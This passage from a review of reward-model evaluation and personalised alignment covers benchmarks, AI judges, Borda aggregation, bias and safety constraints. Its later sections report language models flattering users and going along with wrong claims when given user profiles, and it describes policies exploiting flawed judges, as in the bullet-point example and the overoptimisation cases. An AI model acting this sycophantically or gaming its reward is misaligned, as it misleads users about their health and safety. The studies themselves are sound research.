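| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (original policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best policy, but the least accurate gave the second best. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong because those for Ryan and colleagues' benchmark were only 0.03 to 0.14. But with six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise the two correlations to 0.7 and 0.9, so the result depends heavily on which models the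 researchers include.

The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and two of the policies ended up worse than it. Overoptimisation may explain this and could change the ranking. The judge had agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs contrast answers that follow the criteria with answers that avoid them. A policy's answers are more similar to each other, so they are probably harder to tell apart.

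### Why the first RewardBench stopped predicting results elsewhere

*RewardBench* (2024), which became the standard general benchmark, tests reward models on pairs of answers about chat, reasoning and safety. By late 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

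Leading reward models had little room left to improve on RewardBench. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 31 open reward models, those that scored over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer tests than those that scored about 80%. A 27-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2 scored 95.0% on RewardBench but averaged 67.0% on six newer benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues' own 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 90.3% and averaged 72.7%. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so many of the high scores were not independent signs of progress.

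The test pairs also differ from the answers a reward model must compare during a policy's training. RewardBench took many of its pairs from existing chat benchmarks and includes code with and without planted bugs. The policy writes several answers of similar quality to the same prompt, and perhaps none of them contains such an obvious mistake.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts from people and harder comparisons, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new benchmark has 1,865 cases, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% on those cases instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues report that scores correlate highly with performance in use, but *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this holds for best-of-N selection and often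 fails for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Strong judge models already do well on the new benchmark when they compare two answers at a time. In tests by Lai and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% to 93% in this format at their best settings. Their best scores on PPE-Preference, which records people's votes, were only 63% to 69%. The gap resembles the one between JudgeBench and MT-Bench, and noise in the votes may again explain part of it.

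### Similar accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both judges were about 74% accurate on HelpSteer3, 88% on RewardBench 2 and 65% on PPE-Preference, differing by less than a point on each.

The reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the policy kept improving on tests of maths, code and conversation, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

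The judges differed in how often they chose the right answer for a bad reason. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user's presentation went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained against that judge would learn to add bullet points.

Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training. Counting a choice as correct only if its reason was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. That is promising, but Lai and colleagues used few judges and had trained some of them to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference reasons and checked the judges against them.

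Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models and used another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. The correlations between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' improvement were similarly weak, always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Their theory explains why some errors do not matter. If the policy's answers score 5 on average, training generally makes answers that score 1 or 2 less likely, so it matters little if the reward model ranks those two in the wrong order. Some errors even help. A policy can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already produces often, and scoring those answers too low can push it towards better ones. Shang and colleagues therefore ignore errors in which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The resulting accuracy measure usually predicted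 policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation remained weak.

A policy can also learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly if the model's scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this and shows that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Therefore, no single ranking of reward models based on a fixed set of pairs can be correct for every policy.

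### Whether AI judges recognise good personalisation

Researchers who train a personalised policy often have a judge model grade it, so their conclusions depend on whether the judge agrees with people. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They used real conversations from WildChat to infer facts about 47 users, such as "is a Java developer". Three paid annotators decided which facts were relevant to new prompts, and five language models wrote answers that used those facts.

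The annotators then compared each personalised answer with a generic one from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). They gave a separate rating for each relevant fact, for a total of 1,101 ratings. They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The five models also acted as judges:

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with people's average |
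|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every AI judge rated personalisation more favourably than people did. Llama overrated it most, yet its ratings followed people's most closely. This inflation does little harm when a developer compares two personalised answers, because it raises both ratings, but it misleads a developer who is deciding whether to personalise at all.

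The correlations look low partly because people disagreed too. The annotators' ratings had an average correlation of r = 0.325 with one another. If a fourth annotator were equally consistent, the expected correlation with the first three's average would be about

r / √((1 + 2r) / 3) = 0.44

A judge that perfectly predicted what the three annotators' ratings had in common would reach about 0.77. The best AI judges were therefore somewhat worse than another person and well short of the best possible judge. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3. The annotators were also rating answers for strangers, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a judge can predict what the actual user wants.

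Some judges rewarded answers merely for mentioning the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The models that mentioned the user most in their own answers also rewarded such mentions most as judges. People were almost indifferent to these mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked answers down for them. Training against a judge that rewards them could produce more answers like the restaurant recommendation that mentioned the user's Tesla.

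The judge models also marked too many facts as relevant to a prompt. They marked 40% to 60% of the facts, while people marked about 20%. The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.60) more than people did (0.43), but their agreement with people was only 0.30. After the small Qwen3-4B was trained on human labels, the share of its marked facts that people also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

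Other studies found much closer agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 choices between answers written for a given user profile, and the AI judge matched the majority in 90.14% of cases. *Fund2Persona* (2026) reports 78.7% agreement on personalised financial advice. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual annotators 82% to 97% of the time on whether an answer used irrelevant personal details.

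The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The students compared answers from different models, some before and some after extra training, so the gaps in quality may have been large. Whether an answer contains irrelevant details is also a narrower question than whether personalisation improved it. AI judges may therefore be good enough to catch clear failures but unreliable for measuring a small overall benefit.

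High agreement between two AI judges cannot replace a check against human choices. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two models playing the same simulated students preferred the same answer 80.7% of the time when neither was indifferent. This shows that the simulation does not depend entirely on one model, but real students might still choose differently.

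### How much personalisation is worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much users would gain from answers that suit them. It fits a statistical model to 115,396 votes from Chatbot Arena. The model predicts a user's choice from each answer's accuracy, style and source, and accounts for differences in how much users value each.

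They then drew simulated users from the model and predicted how often each would prefer a selected answer to Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard one. A win rate of 50% means no gain:

| How the system produces the answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten for this user, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Pick the best of ten for this user, with tastes known | 65% |
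| State the user's preferences in Gemini's prompt | 68% |
| Choose a model for this user, then state the preferences in its prompt | 72% |
| Pick the best of six models' answers, with and without stated preferences | 77% |

Picking an answer for the average user depends only on the prompt, so the 11-point gain from picking for a specific user comes from knowing that user. Stating the user's preferences does about as well as picking from ten answers, and it requires generating only one answer. The last three rows come from a smaller set of 100 prompts, on which picking the best of ten answers for this user also won 65%.

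All these figures are predictions, and Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. The comparison between picking and prompting also depends on how links are valued. Links account for 42% of the gain from stating preferences, and the model counts a link as valuable even if it does not work. If links had no value, prompting would win 61% and picking 64%.

The estimates also assume that users' tastes are stable. Arena's data seldom link one person's votes over time, so they usually can't distinguish someone who always likes tables from someone who wanted a table once. If much of the variation is temporary, a user's past choices will predict later ones less well than the simulation suggests. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users and found that the overall ranking misrepresented most users' preferences. But rankings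 based on one person's votes are noisy, so chance may explain some of the differences.

### What a personalised reward can still add

Stating a user's preferences in the prompt works only if they are known. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's known tastes into up to four instructions, such as a request for tables or concise answers. When the tastes were instead learned from 40 choices, prompting kept 63% of the gain it had achieved with known tastes. A personalised reward model can learn these tastes and supply the instructions, although asking the user may be easier when the preference is simple to describe.

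A personalised reward can also pick the best of several finished answers (best-of-N), even when one model wrote them all for the same prompt. Picking the best of ten Gemini answers for the average user wins 56% of the time, and picking the best for the particular user wins 61%. When the system had to choose one of the ten models before seeing any answers, using the prompt and 40 past choices, it won only 54% of the time.

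Selecting among answers still helps when the prompt states the user's preferences. Choosing a model for the user and stating the preferences gives a 72% win rate, and picking from all the answers raises it to 77%. But this gain requires generating up to twelve answers per request instead of one, and it rests on the assumption that the reward model represents the user's tastes exactly.

Dynamic reward models should help most with qualities that users disagree about. In the Arena estimates, 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, but only 9% prefer shorter answers when accuracy and other features are equal. A fixed reward would suit most Arena users on length, but no fixed reward could suit nearly all of them on emoji. Length preferences may differ for the laptop question because they also depend on the prompt.

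Fradkin and colleagues did not train any policy on a personalised reward, so their results do not show whether training would work better than a good prompt. Training might help with preferences that users cannot easily put into words, or with instructions that a policy tends not to follow. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the closest human test, with 28 volunteers, but did not compare the personalised answers with answers from a prompt that stated each volunteer's preferences in the volunteer's own words.

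## Whose preferences the reward should follow, and within what limits

Even a reward model that predicts a user's choices perfectly might not be a good guide to how an assistant should treat that user. The argument for fitting the reward to each person has four premises:

1. People legitimately want different things from the same assistant.
2. A single reward imposes some people's wishes on others.
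3. A system can infer a person's wishes well enough to act on them.
4. Following those wishes serves the person and does not harm others.

### Which differences count

People's tastes in style differ, and the Arena estimates for emoji and tables support this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that people with similar backgrounds can still disagree in meaningful ways. What counts as safe can also vary between users. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on recommendations, gives the examples of horror films and non-halal food, whose suitability depends on a user's age, culture or past trauma.

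The word "legitimately" limits the premise to tastes and values, and excludes factual questions such as whether a disk-repair command is safe.

Satisfying each user is also different from representing a population. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An assistant could describe the main positions, argue from a priority the user states, or give each answer as often as residents give it. If it told each resident what they wanted to hear, it might please all of them without ever showing them the other positions.

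### What pooled comparisons add up to

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe ordinary alignment as the "tyranny of the crowdworker", because it typically relies on feedback from fewer than 100 people. But a larger, more representative group would not fully solve the problem, because of how training combines their choices.

It would be natural to assume that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their average benefit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is not generally true. If the reward model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

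Borda count of an answer = average chance that people prefer it to another answer in the set

The proof assumes unlimited data and random pairs of answers. For example, suppose 60% of users want a short laptop answer and 40% want detail, and those who want detail care much more. Everyone picks the answer they value more:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count, first two answers | Borda count, all three |
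|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 60% | 60% |
| Clear full page | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 40% | 70% |
| Rambling full page | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | – | 20% |

If people compare only the first two answers, the three-line answer ranks first, although the clear page has the higher average value. Adding the rambling page reverses the order, because everyone prefers the clear page to the rambling one. Nobody's tastes have changed, so the ranking depends partly on which other answers are in the data. How strongly people feel has no effect, so every Borda count would stay the same if the 40% valued the clear page at 90 instead of 9.

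Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer the rambling page to the clear one, the clear page's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite would win.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, an assistant for college applicants learns mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Leaving out the grant slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

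The Borda ranking does match the average-value ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-value ranking from anonymous comparisons alone. The average isn't always the right target either, since it can give a lot of weight to a few people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

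A developer can respond to this problem without personalising the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where annotators seem to apply different standards. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Using the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method lowers the scores of contested answers for everyone, but a shared reward still can't give the 60% and the 40% what each group wants.

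### How well reward models serve different groups

In tests by Bose and colleagues, personalised reward models predicted 67% to 71% of real users' choices. An average like this can hide large errors for particular groups, as it did for the novices and experts choosing between short and detailed answers.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven open reward models from 2023 scored the possible answers to 493 US opinion survey questions with how 60 demographic groups answered them. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. They tended to match the same groups well or badly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so switching to another model would not necessarily help a group that the first one served badly. Prompting the models to represent a particular group did not overcome the problem either. These models are old, and scoring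 survey options is quite different from scoring a chatbot's answers.

Newer evidence on stereotypes is also mixed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and studied five highly ranked ones in depth. The leading models tended to score anti-stereotypical continuations of a text above stereotypical ones for race and religion, but did the reverse for gender and occupation. These tendencies can cancel out, so an overall bias score near zero does not show that a model is neutral. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). The bias measures also gave conflicting results. The model that looked least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

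Personalisation also carries the risk that a system will guess who the user is and then rely on a stereotype. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that language models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues in conversation. For several groups, the models kept making this inference even after the user stated a different identity. Cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap" can shift a model's later recommendations towards stereotypes (*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026).

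Both papers reduced the effect by changing the model's internal activity, although the second method worked only for some models and characteristics. The size of the problem is also uncertain. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements of identity produced more bias than subtle cues, so tests that use explicit statements may overstate the bias in ordinary conversations.

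The models in these three studies only answered users. But language models also write user profiles and use them to judge answers, so the same guesses could affect a reward. Kirk and colleagues point out that people whom the default serves badly may also have to do the most work to correct it.

Whether a system can infer wishes "well enough" therefore depends on the evidence it uses and how much harm a mistake could do. A system that misjudges from someone's own choices whether they like emoji does little harm, but it could do much more by wrongly guessing their religion or income from their slang.

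### A user who prefers flattering medical advice

Suppose a user has had chest pain for two days, believes it is stress, and has always chosen reassuring answers. A personalised reward model may score "You're probably right, try to rest" above "This could be your heart, so get help now". Even if the model correctly predicts which answer the user would choose, the user could die from following it.

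The user's real wish is probably to stay healthy, as a defender of tailoring could reply, but the reward model learns from choices between answers, and the user makes those choices before finding out which advice was right. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes more generally that preferences and well-being often diverge, for example when people prefer flattery to truth. Kirk and colleagues likewise do not assume that users would, on reflection, endorse the results of personalisation. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that feedback from real users can fail to reveal this kind of problem.

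Several experiments have measured whether personal information makes models agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak overall taste for agreement in human preference data, also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim and suited to a particular fictional user. They counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. A profile of someone else made little difference.

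The models may be especially likely to go along with the chest-pain user. When given no user profile, they wrongly went along with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

*Memadapter* (2026) reports a larger effect. Adding accurate and relevant memories cut a model's accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 75 questions.

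Other results are more reassuring. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on exam questions after users had stated wrong answers. Personalisation made no significant difference to the rate of agreement with the user for eight models on philosophy questions and for seven on law questions. It did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, but found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

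Differences in test design probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their messages to provoke agreement, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which also reports that memory can amplify sycophancy, deliberately included users' misconceptions. A law exam question has little to do with most users' profiles, so the worrying results seem more relevant to a personal question, such as one about the user's own chest pain. However, none of these tests isolates medical advice.

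All these experiments put personal information in the prompt and did not train a policy on a personalised reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer by training models on rubrics that Claude Opus wrote for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". Llama 3.2 3B wrongly agreed with 39.9% of claims after training on these rubrics, 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values, and 37.9% after training with a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase wrongful agreement, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a profile that lists supportiveness as a value could easily lead to a rubric that rewards agreement.

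The best reply is to separate the tone of an answer from its content. The user's taste for reassurance can reasonably determine how gently the assistant delivers the warning, but not whether it delivers it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* similarly recommends that models giving personal advice adapt to how users see themselves while still giving constructive guidance. Tone and content can't always be separated, since a very gentle warning may not persuade the user to see a doctor. But the distinction keeps most of the benefit of tailoring. On this view, the fourth premise fails when following a preference would change what the assistant presents as true or safe.

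### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which no lower tier can override a higher one:

1. The law forbids some outputs for everyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide.
2. Each company or developer community sets further limits on behaviour that is legal but disputed or risky for society. One might allow a model with far-right or far-left values, while another permits only centrist positions.
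3. Users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the assistant remembers.

They suggest that several traditions in political philosophy could support such limits. Under Mill's harm principle, for example, people could shape their own assistant as long as this does not harm others. The principle would support limiting an assistant that helps someone write hateful posts, but it gives much less reason to limit flattering medical advice, which mainly endangers the person who asked for it.

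Where the law doesn't forbid such advice, the company decides. This is the proposal's weakest point, because Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape company limits, and a company may profit from telling users what they like to hear. The tiers set out who should decide but not how to build the decision into a reward.

### A constraint that no personal reward can override

A developer could add a shared safety score to the personal reward. Suppose the chest-pain user's reward puts the reassuring answer 2 points ahead of the warning, and the safety score puts it 1 point behind. The warning wins only if the safety score has a weight above 2. For a user whose reward puts the reassuring answer 6 points ahead, the weight would have to exceed 6. A constraint avoids this problem:

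choose the answer with the highest personal reward among those with safety score ≥ threshold

The reassuring answer is then ruled out, however much the user likes it. Some current methods lack this protection. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a personalised reward model, acknowledges that its framework does not enforce safety limits and suggests adding a shared safety model.

One way to get a safety score is to learn it from many people's preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will learn to score safe behaviour higher if everyone prefers it. But the model may also learn preferences unrelated to safety, such as those of a majority that supplies most of the data.

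The strongest objection to a shared constraint is that it imposes a single standard on everyone. *SafeCRS* criticises existing safety methods for blocking the same content for all users and so missing personal sensitivities. A developer could meet this criticism by letting user profiles tighten the constraint but never loosen it. Someone with a history of trauma could then exclude violent films, but a pharmacist who needs exact overdose thresholds would still be subject to a limit meant for the general public.

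### Profiles that users can edit

Letting users read and correct their profiles gives them some control over a system's guesses, but it does not solve the medical case, because the profile may already be correct. The chest-pain user could read "prefers reassurance", agree and leave it unchanged. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the profile that matched the user increased wrongful agreement while the mismatched one barely did, so a more accurate profile could make the problem worse. They suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement, but the system would have to recognise such questions.

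Privacy is a further objection. A profile that could improve medical advice would contain medical information, and Kirk and colleagues consider the privacy risk especially severe in healthcare. A detailed profile is more damaging if someone steals it. Kirk and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more willing to disclose personal information to a personalised assistant, so the profile may keep growing. Deleting an entry may not help much, because a model can infer the fact again from the conversation.

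Kirk and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how the system collects information. Learning from users' behaviour without asking them makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, while asking for explicit ratings takes more of users' time and tends to reinforce their existing biases.

### Revising shared values by vote

Some decisions need one answer for everyone, such as a rule for moderating an online community, and the values behind that answer may change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to update them without retraining the whole system:

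1. Learn a set of shared reward features and a few weights for each participant, as in LoRe.
2. Have a language model write several candidate answers. A "jury" of participants' reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. From time to time, ask new participants a small set of questions, fit their weights to the same features and add them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer. Adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the result, which is useful because language models often produce several similar answers.

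The voting rule can decide the outcome. Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using six moral concerns such as care, equality and purity. When all 30 jurors came from the same century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, they did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose one answer under instant runoff and another under a Borda count. An explicit vote at least lets people see and argue about the rule, whereas ordinary reward training applies a Borda count without anyone choosing it.

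If each jury includes participants from the last ω rounds of recruitment, and δ is the most that society's values can shift between rounds, then

distance between the jury's values and society's ≤ error in the weights + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

With five rounds and a δ of 0.1, the last term is 0.2. More rounds give a larger jury and usually a smaller sampling error, but the earliest jurors are more out of date.

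The strongest objection is that the features never change. Freedman imagines an AI system that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop aligned to the values of their time. If features learned in 1956 included nothing about online privacy, no new juror's weights could represent a concern for it. The bound would not show this problem because it compares values using only the existing features. The evidence is also thin, since Freedman simulated all the jurors and chose their values by hand.

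A vote also produces one result for everybody, so it can impose the majority's wishes on the minority. It therefore seems better suited to setting the shared safety constraint than to choosing the length of an answer about laptops. It is somewhat better for privacy, because only the participants have to reveal their preferences.

### Letting providers compete

Competition may also protect users even if no company shares their goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind and finds that personalisation helps.

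In a simplified version of their example, two patients don't know which treatment is right for them, but two companies' assistants do. Company 1 gains 0.25 if patient 1 chooses the right treatment and 0.75 if patient 2 chooses none. Company 2 gains the same amounts with the patients swapped. If each company must offer both patients the same assistant, it earns only 0.25 by informing them and 0.75 by keeping them uninformed, so both companies may stay silent. With personalised assistants, company 1 can inform only patient 1 and company 2 can inform only patient 2, so both patients learn the right treatment.

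The general theorem has two main conditions, which Collina and colleagues call "weak market alignment" and which only some of the providers have to meet:

- Each provider's interests are a sum of separate interests in what each user does.
- Each user's interests are close to a positively weighted mixture of those providers' interests in that user.

In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that has only the information these providers share. If a user were doing worse, at least one provider could gain by offering that user a better assistant. When every user gets the same assistant, the guarantee requires stronger conditions, including that each provider's interests be close to a positively weighted mixture of the users' interests.

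Collina and colleagues checked the conditions using opinion-survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The weak condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added providers, but some groups were harder to match than others. This shows that the models' opinions are varied enough to cover most groups' views, but not that real companies' commercial interests meet the condition.

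The theorem also assumes that users know which assistant serves them best and can switch freely. The chest-pain user may not be able to tell good medical advice from bad, and would probably choose the company that offers reassurance. Switching may also be hard if another company cannot read the profile that holds years of a user's preferences. And in the model, each user's welfare depends only on that user's own actions, so the theorem does not cover harm that one person's personalised assistant does to others.
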